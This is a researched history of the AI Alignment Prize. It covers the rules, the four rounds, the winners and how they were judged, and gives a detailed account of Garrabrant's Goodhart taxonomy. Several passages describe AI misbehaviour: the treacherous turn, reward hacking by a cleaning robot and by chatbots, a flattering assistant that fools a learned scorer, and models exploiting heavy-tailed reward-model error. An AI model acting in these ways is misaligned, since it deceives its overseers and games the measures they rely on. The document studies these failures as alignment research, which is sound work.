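# The AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019: rules, judging, winning ideas and why it ended

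## What the prize was and how its four rounds ran

The AI Alignment Prize was a contest for publicly posted writing on AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems more capable than humans have goals that fit human goals. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it on LessWrong, an online forum, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for it. It opened on 3 November 2017 and ended in January 2019, after four rounds and 17 awards totaling $60,000.

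### Alignment and LessWrong in 2017

No AI system in 2017 came close to general human ability. The best-known results of that autumn were in board games. In October, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. People working on alignment were concerned with future systems that could plan better than the people who built them. If the designers of such a system state its goal badly, they may be unable to stop it, and the more capable it is, the more thoroughly it will achieve the wrong thing. Nobody could experiment on such a system, so most of the research was theory about how an idealised agent would behave.

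Much of this work appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The risks of advanced AI became one of its main subjects. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Activity on the site had declined by the mid-2010s. In late 2017 a small team was rebuilding it, and for some months the new version was called LesserWrong. The prize had no website of its own, and the organisers announced each round in an ordinary LessWrong post. Many participants entered by leaving a link in the comments.

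Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, kept a blog on rationality. Slepnev had long contributed to LessWrong as cousin_it and had written mostly about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Christiano worked at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, and blogged about his own approach to alignment.

### Agents, rewards and proxies

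The winning entries use a handful of technical terms, and a cleaning robot is enough to explain them.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. Since an agent is rarely certain what an action will lead to, it weighs each number by a probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose a clean floor is worth 10 to the robot, a half-clean floor 6, and a flat battery before any cleaning 0. A fast plan with a 70% chance of a clean floor and a 30% chance of a flat battery has an expected utility of 7. A cautious plan that is certain to leave the floor half clean has an expected utility of 6, so the robot takes the fast plan. The robot gives no weight to anything the designers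 left out of the function, such as the cat.

*Reinforcement learning* means training or designing an agent to choose actions that bring it high numerical reward over time. At each step, the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The aim is to maximise the total reward. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. The robot's designers then only have to arrange for it to receive the right rewards, rather than write down the value of every state of the floor.

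A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, part of a robot's policy might be to turn left at a wall and return to the charger when its battery is below 10%. Training adjusts the policy, and the best policy, in this technical sense, is the one with the highest expected total reward, even if the designers dislike the resulting behaviour.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal. If designers give a cleaning robot one point for each gram of dust it sucks up, dust collected is their proxy for a clean floor. It is a fair one as long as the robot only drives around and vacuums. In a room with 50 grams of dust, cleaning once earns 50 points. But if the robot empties its bag on the carpet after each pass and starts again, it earns 500 points after ten passes, and the floor is no cleaner than after one. Much of the prize-winning work concerns some version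 of this gap between proxy and goal.

### The rules of November 2017

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for work "advancing understanding of AI alignment" and promised further prizes if the first succeeded. They planned to divide the money among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, at least $1,000 for second and at least $500 for each other winner. Participants could submit a link by comment or email until 9pm Pacific time on 31 December 2017. The organisers would judge entries subjectively, with Christiano making the final decision, and hand out the awards by 15 January 2018.

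An entry had to be the participant's own work, contain novel ideas about alignment, and first appear online between 3 November and 31 December. It could be any length. Scott Garrabrant, who won the round, pointed the judges to an earlier post of his on the same subject so that they could choose to count only what he had added since November. He had added one more category, names for the categories, more examples and a discussion of remedies. Caspar Oesterheld, another winner, listed a related post that he had updated in December, but noted that it did not count because he had first put it online in September.

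Mowshowitz and Slepnev set several other rules in reply to questions in the comments. They limited each person to one win but let people submit as many ideas as they liked, preferably as one package. They allowed teams and accepted a Google document as publication. When a participant asked whether he could keep improving his essay after the deadline, they asked him for a frozen copy, out of fairness to the others. A professional alignment researcher asked whether to stand aside to encourage newcomers, and they replied that they did not want to exclude experts. People who already worked on alignment for a living went on to win much of the money.

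The prize was open to technical and philosophical work and to strategic research on "related social, economic or political issues". The organisers linked to a list of possible topics, but entries did not have to come from it. Oesterheld observed that the list left out decision theory, entered two pieces on the subject anyway, and won $2,000 for them. The organisers told another reader that a paper could also qualify if it argued that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought.

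The judges did not want work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, which they called "also understudied", unless it bore on future systems smarter than humans. They did not want general AI research either, and if an entry happened to advance AI as a whole, they would give it no credit for that.

The call was so open that some people were unsure what the organisers wanted. One commenter wrote that the vagueness made him hesitate because he couldn't tell whether entering would be a good use of his time. Others suggested that the organisers link to existing articles they would shortlist. After the first results came out, a reader told Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) that he hadn't realised a blog post might count, and that he might otherwise have tried to submit something.

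The prize belonged to no organisation. In 2018 a reader asked whether people could add money in a tax-advantaged way, perhaps through a donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley. The organisers replied "it's just us" and said the prize had no tie to MIRI or anyone else.

### The four rounds

| Round | Period for entries | Announced pool | Paid | Entries | Awards |
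|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | $5,000 | $15,000 | over 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 January to 31 March 2018 | at least $10,000 | $15,000 | 37 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | at least $10,000 | $10,000 | from 12 participants | 2 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | at least $10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | | $35,000 | $60,000 | | 17 |

The first round went better than the organisers had expected. On 15 January 2018, Mowshowitz and colleagues reported over 40 entries and tripled the prize money. They also named six winners, one more than their own limit. Garrabrant received $5,000 and the other five received $2,000 each.

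In the same post they opened the second round. They kept the rules but now stated the prize pool as a minimum of $10,000, with at least $5,000 for first place, and said they would raise it again if the entries were good enough. They did raise it, and in April they paid out $15,000 in prizes that fell in even steps from $5,000 to $1,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018).

The organisers kept the $10,000 minimum for the third round but widened the dates. Earlier rounds had accepted only work that appeared during the round itself. Round 3 accepted anything posted between 1 January and 30 June 2018 that nobody had submitted to an earlier round. This let in work that had come out during round 2 without entering it, as well as posts from the first two weeks of January, which had been too late for round 1 and too early for round 2. The organisers left another two-week gap in July, between rounds 3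 and 4. Even with the longer window, round 3 was the only round in which they paid no more than the minimum.

The count for round 3 is not quite comparable with the others because it is a count of participants, who could each send in several pieces. One participant submitted three separate texts on strategy in a single comment. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced the results of that round, they limited each participant to one entry from round 4 onward, "though possibly in multiple parts", rather than a list of pieces on different topics. They also gave people five and a half months, until the end of the year, because the number of entries had dropped and they thought that two and a half months might be too short. The minimum pool and the minimum first prize did not change.

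The last round drew 10 entries. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev made four awards totaling $20,000, the most of any round, and closed the contest. As the number of participants fell, the share of entries that won an award rose from about one in seven in each of the first two rounds to four in ten in the last. The average award also doubled, from $2,500 in round 1 to $5,000 in rounds 3 and 4.

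### The seventeen awards

Some awards were for a single post and others for a body of work, so well over 17 texts won. Garrabrant's second award, for example, covered four posts. Asked whether he would enter again, he waited until the last minute to see whether one post would stand out. None did, so he offered Mowshowitz and colleagues four: *Robustness to Scale*, *Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability), *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* and *Knowledge is Freedom*. He listed them from most to least karma and said his own ranking was the reverse. He asked the judges to pick whichever post or set of posts they thought best. They accepted all four as his entry, which won $4,000.

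Alex Zhu won $1,000 in the same round for several LessWrong posts, including *Reframing misaligned AGI’s*, which the results announcement linked to. Zhu asks readers to imagine well-meaning friends who misunderstand and dismiss the concerns people raise with them, and then to imagine those friends with drastically more power. He thinks an AI that learned from human approval and kept improving itself would by default turn out like these friends, and that the result might be much the same as if it were malicious.

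Stuart Armstrong's award was looser still. It named one post and added his other LessWrong posts from the period of the round.

| Round | Winner | Work | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | *Goodhart Taxonomy* | How pursuit of a proxy goes wrong | $5,000 |
| 1 | Tobias Baumann | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* | An extra goal that draws threats away from what people value | $2,000 |
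| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | Three posts on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | A learner that can hand a decision to an adviser | $2,000 |
| 1 | John Maxwell | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration* | A system that forms its own concepts for describing the world | $2,000 |
| 1 | Alex Mennen | Posts on legibility to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents | How agents can predict one another; how to infer what an agent wants | $2,000 |
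| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, and a post on futarchy (decision-making by prediction market) | Which theory of rational choice such systems follow in practice | $2,000 |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* | Sources of misalignment in agents that learn from reward | $5,000 |
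| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | *Robustness to Scale* and three other posts | Whether an alignment method survives a change in the system's ability, and other questions | $4,000 |
| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, and other posts | How to settle values that people leave undefined | $3,000 |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* | Agents that pick at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions | $2,000 |
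| 2 | Alex Zhu | *Reframing misaligned AGI’s* and other posts | What a misaligned but well-meaning AI would be like | $1,000 |
| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* | A research plan built on the mathematics of learning | $7,500 |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* and *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* | How to stop an agent from making changes its task did not require | $2,500 |
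| 4 | Alexander Turner | *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* | The same problem, with a different penalty | $7,500 |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | *Embedded Agency* (a sequence of posts) | Agents that are part of the world they reason about | $7,500 |
| 4 | Ryan Carey | *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* | How to keep an AI willing to accept correction or shutdown | $2,500 |
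| 4 | Wei Dai | *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* | What can go wrong on the human side when people rely on AI | $2,500 |

The organisers also gave each winner's affiliation for the first two rounds. Garrabrant and Kosoy were at MIRI, and Baumann and Oesterheld were at the Foundational Research Institute, which worked on reducing future suffering. Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Hutter and Everitt were at the Australian National University, and Everitt was also at DeepMind. Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu had no affiliation.

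Fourteen people shared the 17 awards. The limit of one win per person evidently applied only within a round, because Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three times and Turner twice. Kosoy received $11,500, Turner $10,000, and Garrabrant $9,000 plus a share of the $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*. Awards won or shared by these three made up $38,000 of the total.

The organisers announced four payments of $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000, for a total of $60,000. The individual awards in the table add up to the same sum. LessWrong's wiki page on the prize gives the total as $50,000, but it lists the same four payments, so the lower figure appears to be an addition error.

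### Christiano's parallel prize

Christiano held a separate contest, *Prize for probable problems*, in the spring of 2018, while the second round was open. He offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. The $60,000 does not include this contest.

The approach was iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Training then produces a new assistant that can answer equally well alone. The person uses copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped the assistant would become more capable with each cycle and still act as the person at the start would have wanted. An objector could try to show, for instance, that small errors grow from one cycle to the next, or that some questions cannot be broken into parts that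 a person and a few assistants can handle.

Both contests depended on Christiano's money and asked for written arguments, but the second accepted only objections to one research programme. In the comments on the closing announcement, a doctoral student told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that he had never entered the Alignment Prize but had submitted to Christiano's call for problems. He said he had hoped to have more worth writing up once he was further into his PhD.

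## How the judges chose the winners

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) said that judging would be subjective and that Christiano would make the final decision. They published no scoring system. When a reader asked whether the two organisers were also the judges, they said they were and that they might bring in others if things went well. There is no sign that they did.

The same arrangement applied in round 2, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev opened "under the same rules as before". In the call for round 3, they described the rules as largely unchanged but did not mention who would decide. All three men signed the results of round 1, but only Mowshowitz and Slepnev signed those of rounds 2 and 4, where they described Christiano as the funder. He may have left more of the judging to them, or the judging may not have changed.

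In round 1, the judges took about two weeks to compare all the entries, not counting any reading they had done in advance.

### The reasons for the awards

In the first three rounds, the judges wrote a sentence or two about each winner, and these comments are the best guide to their standards. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave no reasons for the four awards in round 4.

The rules asked for novel ideas, but the judges evidently accepted clearer arrangements of known ones, which could win first prize. Garrabrant's round 1 post was about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to fail once someone optimises for it. Mowshowitz and Slepnev acknowledged that the law was already widely known, but thought it very valuable to break it down in a new way. In round 2 they praised Everitt and Hutter for tying together a lot of previous work.

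The judges also valued rigour. They called Everitt and Hutter's paper detailed and rigorous, and they rewarded Kosoy's mathematics in the first and second rounds. But several people won for a promising start. Oesterheld took a new approach, Baumann worked out a promising idea in more detail than before, and one of Mennen's posts was "a potentially good step" towards alignment in the real world.

The judges also considered whether a piece gave other people something to discuss. They said that Zhu's posts had led to a surprising amount of good discussion, and in round 3 they valued Kosoy's research agenda partly because others could argue with it. This standard is harder to apply fairly than the others, because a post may attract replies when its author is well known on LessWrong or its subject is easy to have an opinion about, and a long technical paper may attract few even if it is correct.

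The judges explained why they liked each winner, but not why they preferred it to other entries. In round 2, for example, they wrote that each of Garrabrant's four posts was a small but noticeable step forward, and that Armstrong had been very productive at finding ways that human values are under-defined. They did not explain why Garrabrant received $1,000 more.

When one participant asked how far an entry should stand on its own, the organisers said they preferred a self-contained piece, because an entry full of links to its author's earlier writing might be hard to judge.

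### John Maxwell's entry

Maxwell won his award for *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*. "Friendly AI" was an older name, popular on LessWrong, for a powerful AI that is good for people, and an ontology here is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world. As the title suggests, Maxwell wanted to reach friendly AI through a system that generates its own concepts. The judges Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that they "aren't fans" of the overall proposal but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing on their own.

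A longer version of what seems to be the same verdict appears in the comments on *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (2018), Slepnev's post about the feedback he had been sending to participants. The exchange there is almost certainly between Maxwell, defending his entry, and Slepnev, criticising it.

Maxwell compared his approach to software design. An engineer can work from the bottom up, at the risk of building parts that turn out to be useless, or from the top down, at the risk of assuming parts that nobody can build. He thought a large project needed both. He argued that contests like this one were a good place for top-down work because academic journals already publish bottom-up work.

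Maxwell did not find it interesting to hear that a component was not fully specified, because every component of a top-down design is vague at first. In the comments on *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, he listed objections he would find more interesting: that the finished system would not do what people need, that one of its components could not be made secure, or that a component looked at least as hard to build as the whole. Even the last two would not necessarily rule out the design. He would count it as progress to reduce an impossibly difficult problem to parts that were only extremely difficult.

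Slepnev thought software was a poor model for alignment. He gave the example of Ron Jeffries, a programmer who tried to write a Sudoku solver by following a popular development method. Jeffries did not know about backtracking search, the standard technique of trying a digit and undoing it when it leads to a contradiction, and he blundered around for a few weeks before stopping. Slepnev preferred to compare alignment to fundamental science, where people have to understand things step by step. His criterion was whether the work advanced his understanding of alignment. He said the essay took several such steps at the start, but then spent many pages on a software design that had not advanced his understanding at all.

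This is the closest any judge came to stating a standard, and it explains the award. If Slepnev was judging by what he had learned, he could credit Maxwell for the opening and ignore the design, whereas a judge looking for a workable plan would have had to reject the essay.

Slepnev also suggested that the organisers should perhaps tell contestants to "advance the frontier of understanding by one inch" instead of solving the whole problem. This would have been useful advice for people unsure what to submit. The organisers did not add it to the rules for rounds 2 or 3, but their call for round 2 linked to Slepnev's post.

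### Feedback before the deadline

The organisers offered comments on early entries so that people could revise them before the deadline. They told Garrabrant, for instance, that the easiest way to improve his post was to add simple real-world examples to each section. For round 2, they warned that the number of entries might limit their feedback.

Not everyone got the same help. Berick Cook, who entered close to the first deadline, heard nothing until he asked Mowshowitz and Slepnev for comments after the results. Slepnev then emailed him, and Cook entered round 2 earlier, hoping to get feedback before the deadline. Another unsuccessful participant also got an email after asking for one. Roland Pihlakas, who entered several rounds, said people were more likely to get feedback when they asked for it.

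The offer gave people their only reason to enter early. One reader had warned Mowshowitz and Slepnev that participants would do better to wait, since a late entry could draw on everything others had posted. He wanted Christiano to promise extra credit to anyone whose entry helped a later one. The organisers do not seem to have adopted his suggestion.

Some participants valued the feedback about as much as the money. After winning, Maxwell told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding, and he encouraged people to comment on the entries they read. A reader called Raemon replied that he wished he had commented more, but the entries were so long and serious that he felt he had to set aside a lot of time for them. Slepnev sent Maxwell more feedback but urged him to get other opinions too, because Slepnev considered himself "not the smartest person in the room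 by far".

### Slepnev's warning about black boxes

Slepnev wrote in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* that some of his email exchanges had taught him a lot, but that mostly he had repeated the same point. He illustrated it with people building a bridge across a river. On their side are mathematics, physics and computer science, which they understand well enough to build with. On the far side they can see desire, empathy, comprehension and respect, which would be very useful for the bridge. But nobody knows how these work inside, and the builders cannot reach them until the bridge is finished.

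Machine learning seems to offer a way round this. Perhaps a neural network could learn to imitate something like human values, and the builders would not have to understand values at all. Slepnev thought this was too dangerous to rely on, because an imitation can pass many tests and still go wrong. He gave three examples:

- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a trained system misreads them.
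- A treacherous turn is a change in an AI that behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.
- A nonsentient upload is a computer copy of a person that acts like the original but has no experiences.

He concluded that people need to understand how the original works inside, so that their version behaves similarly for the right reasons. He credited the point to an essay Yudkowsky had written a decade earlier.

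Suppose a team wants an assistant that writes respectful messages. Nobody on the team can define respect, so they ask people to label many messages as respectful or disrespectful and train a network to predict the labels. The network agrees with people on 99% of new messages. The team then has the assistant write 1,000 drafts of each message and send the one the network scores highest.

Now suppose the network has really learned to count polite phrases. This works on ordinary messages, where politeness and respect usually go together. But it is wrong about perhaps ten of the 1,000 drafts, and a few of those are full of flattery meant to trick the reader into agreeing to something. Those few contain the most polite phrases, so they get the highest scores, and the assistant sends one of them almost every time. Although the network is wrong about only 1% of all drafts, it is wrong about nearly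 all the drafts the assistant sends.

So Slepnev was right that passing tests is not enough, but it is less clear that the team has to understand how the network represents respect. One commenter asked him whether it might be enough to prove that a learning method is reliable under certain conditions, without knowing everything the network has learned. In the example, the team might be able to rule out the flattery by proving that the network gives a low score to any message very different from the ones it trained on.

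Another commenter agreed and wanted to separate black boxes that people have good reason to trust from those they can hardly reason about. His example of the first kind was HCH, an idealised version of the amplification scheme that Christiano was working on. Slepnev apparently replied that such guarantees were possible but very hard to get, and that he would welcome any progress. This was weaker than the position in his post, and participants who had read only the post could have concluded that he would reject any proposal with a trained model in it.

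### What counted as an entry

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a round 2 submission by Stuart Armstrong and a co-author, supports part of Slepnev's warning. It proves that one cannot infer anything about what a person wants from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how the person makes decisions. For example, a man who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and his moves fit both explanations.

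This paper had appeared in December 2017, so under the rules it was too early for round 2. Armstrong also submitted a November paper on how to get answers from a question-answering AI without letting it manipulate people. Mowshowitz and Slepnev accepted both papers. They also accepted Alexey Turchin's paper with David Denkenberger, which Turchin told them had been online as a preprint since December and was due for official publication in early 2018.

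None of the three papers won. The exceptions may still have been unfair to anyone who had a paper from December and assumed the dates would be enforced.

The judges were just as relaxed about how much one person could submit. Besides Garrabrant's four posts, they accepted three pieces from Oesterheld in round 2: a paper, a blog post and a proof he had written as a comment. He pointed them to a caveat about the proof himself. Accepting several pieces suited people who wrote a lot, since modest pieces could add up to a prize. It also made entries harder to compare, and the organisers ended the practice in round 4. In round 3, one prolific participant asked the judges to leave out some of his posts if he won, because he thought one post would get more attention alone than as one of three.

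### The losing entries

After round 1, Cook asked Mowshowitz and Slepnev for links to all the entries. Slepnev did not want to promise to publish them all, because much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. He admitted that this answer was "a bit contentious".

Cook came to accept this view, but Pihlakas did not. He argued that the organisers could do both if they labelled the entries properly, and that readers could then decide what was worth developing. This seems right, since listing the other entries below the winners would hardly have hidden the winners. The list might have embarrassed some entrants, but they had all agreed to post their work in public, and many had already linked to it in the comments. Only the entries that arrived by email were hard to find.

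Organisers of later contests were more open. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano later founded, ran a competition on how to get an AI to report what it knows. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. They also promised to publish summaries of the proposals along with counterexamples. This was easier for them because all the entrants were working on the same problem, and one counterexample can be enough to show why a proposal fails. The AI Alignment Prize, by contrast, accepted entries on subjects ranging from decision theory to economic policy.

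Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano gave only joint verdicts, so readers cannot tell whether they ever disagreed. Even a broad contest can reveal more about its judging. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes comments from individual judges under the winning essays. One judge wrote that an essay had been among their nominations for a top prize.

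### Subjective judging and repeat winners

Judging by personal impression suited this contest. It would have been hard to write a scoring system that worked for both a 67-page paper and a short blog post, and participants might have started writing for the score. One commenter opposed more explicit rules for this reason in the discussion of the round 2 results. The judges could also reward part of an essay, as they did with Maxwell's, and increase the prize money when they liked the entries.

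The choice of winners depended heavily on the taste of three people. Slepnev advised participants on drafts that he later helped judge, and his advice rested on a view of alignment research that Maxwell and others disputed. He also encouraged particular readers to enter. The judging could not have been anonymous, since most people posted their work under their usual names and the judges noted in round 2 that Garrabrant and Kosoy had won before.

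Those two and Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards. Their share of the money was much larger in the second half of the contest.

| Round | Total paid | Awards won or shared by Garrabrant, Kosoy or Turner | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | $7,000 | 47% |
| 2 | $15,000 | $6,000 | 40% |
| 3 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 4 | $20,000 | $15,000 | 75% |
| All | $60,000 | $38,000 | 63% |

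The last column includes the whole $7,500 prize for *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski. If half of that goes to Demski, the three received $34,250, or 57% of the total. They also won or shared four of the five first prizes.

The judges may have favoured people they already knew, but the same few researchers would also keep winning if they did much of the best work and kept entering, especially once there were only ten or twelve competitors. Turner's awards also count against favouritism. He told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that he had developed his first winning idea in his spare time, while doing research on molecule design. In the first two rounds, three of the 11 awards went to people with no affiliation, although they received only $5,000 of the $30,000.

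Some readers were still put off. After the last round, one told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that submitting anything had come to feel pointless, because the winners would mostly be people with a certain level of prestige who would have done the work anyway.

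## Four ways a proxy fails: Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that inflation follows the growth of bank deposits, and starts to restrict deposits. Banks then find other ways to lend, and deposits no longer predict inflation. The better-known version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

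Garrabrant won the first round with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which he posted on 30 December 2017. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. He illustrated each with a basketball example and suggested remedies for it.

### The four kinds

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant noted that the best player of the time was only 6'3", and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Similarly, if a team trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on a short test, part of the winner's lead is luck. Garrabrant advises choosing the highest scorer anyway and looking for proxies that track the goal more closely. To estimate how good the winner is, the team can use a second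 test whose errors are independent of the first test's.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when a pattern found in ordinary cases does not hold at extreme values of the proxy. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. The standard AI example is overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Garrabrant recommends choosing options with a high proxy value, but not so high that they differ drastically from the cases where people learned to trust the proxy. He names quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions, as one way to do this.

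He also gives a geometric example, a cloud of points in which the proxy and the goal tend to rise together but no point can lie outside a circle around the centre. Among a few dozen points, the one with the highest proxy value probably does well on the goal too. Among billions, the limit set by the circle determines which point has the highest proxy value, and the correlation no longer matters. That point lies at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is as high as possible and the goal is back at its average.

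*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising basketball. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but chatbots now provide one. People who know a lot about a question often write longer answers, so a system that rates answers may learn to favour length, and a chatbot can then raise its ratings with padding. Garrabrant suggests choosing between existing options instead of changing the proxy directly. When that is impossible, he suggests using statistics to check that the proxy causes the goal.

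*Adversarial Goodhart* happens because using a proxy gives other agents a reason to make it match their own goals. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height. Garrabrant's AI example is the treacherous turn, in which the AI is the adversary and the designers' proxy is its good behaviour during training.

Garrabrant had little to offer against this. An employer can keep its performance measures secret from its staff, but he doubted that secrecy would work against a superintelligence. His other idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. He stressed that this was not a good plan, but he had no better one. If people search for a plan that is likely to get them to Mars, an adversary could propose one that also kills them. If they search for the fastest trip instead, any extra step would slow the adversary's plan down,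 and it would lose to a faster one. But the fastest trip might involve an acceleration no passenger could survive, which is an extremal failure.

### A case that fits two kinds

The cleaning robot that empties its bag on the carpet to collect the same dust again is hard to classify. It increases the amount of dust collected without making the floor cleaner, which looks like causal Goodhart. It also collects 500 grams in a room that contains 50, which looks like extremal Goodhart.

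Under Garrabrant's test, a causal failure disappears if people only pick out situations in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of acting to raise it. Among 1,000 robots that clean normally and receive no reward, those that collect the most dust are probably in the dustiest rooms and have done the most good, so the failure disappears and the case is causal. If the 1,000 robots instead run randomly generated programs, one of them may happen to dump its dust and collect it again, and anyone who picks the highest total will pick that robot. The failure remains, so the case looks extremal.

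So both the classification and the remedy depend on which robots one picks from. Choosing between existing robots works for the ordinary ones, but with the random programs, the designers would need a limit, such as ignoring any total above what the room could plausibly contain.

### Normal and heavy-tailed noise

In a simple regressional case, 100 candidates each have a true value V, and a judge sees only the proxy U = V + X, where X is noise independent of V. Both V and X follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

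The variances add up, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The top proxy score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. The expected true value of a candidate with score *u* is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 2.

The winner's expected true value is about 1.77, half its score. The candidate with the highest true value would have been worth 2.51.

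| Candidates | Top proxy score | Winner's expected true value | Value of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four because a wider search still finds a better winner, even though the judge always overestimates how good that winner is.

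A later LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that is just as informative at the top of the range as in the middle has not stopped being a good measure. The calculation supports this objection, since an extra point of proxy raises expected true value by half a point at every score.

But the objection and Garrabrant's advice both depend on the shape of the noise. Normal noise has light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. A score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from V and X both being 5 as from V being 0 and X being 10. If the noise instead has a heavy tail, exceeding any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/x², a score of 10 is more than 30,000 times as likely to come from noise alone as from an even split.

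With this noise, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected true value of roughly 0.3. The highest-scoring of a million has less than 0.01, about the same as a random pick. A larger search selects candidates with larger errors, even though the noise is still independent of the true value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in language model training. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model with strange answers, developers penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance as *KL divergence*, which is 0 when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities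 diverge.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty works when the reward model's error has light tails. As developers relax the penalty, the best policies become more useful without limit. When the error has heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward and still be no more useful than the original model.

With the noise from the last example, the reward model overrates about one answer in a trillion by a million points or more. If the language model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, roughly the same as if it wrote two answers and kept the better one. Those answers score well only by mistake, so they are no better than any others.

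Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warned that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

### The paper with Manheim

David Manheim, who had written about Goodhart's law before, worked with Garrabrant to make the scheme more formal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), they imagine a *regulator* who wants to achieve a goal in a system but can only observe a metric. They kept the four categories and left the regressional one mostly unchanged, but subdivided the other three.

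They distinguish two types of extremal failure. In one, the regulator's model is too simple. A straight line may fit the observed data well but be far off outside the range of that data. In the other, the system works differently at the extreme. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than it does higher up.

Garrabrant's post had described causal Goodhart as one mistake, acting on a correlation that is not causal. The paper describes three ways in which a regulator's action can break the link between metric and goal:

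- The regulator changes a shared cause of both. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, students may do better on two different tests, but their result on one will predict less about their result on the other.
- The regulator changes something that lies between the goal and the metric. The metric can rise while the goal stays where it was.
- The regulator changes the metric directly, like a teacher who alters the grades.

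Manheim and Garrabrant add that causal failures do not require uncertainty. A regulator who understands wind perfectly can still forget that many windmills will slow the wind down.

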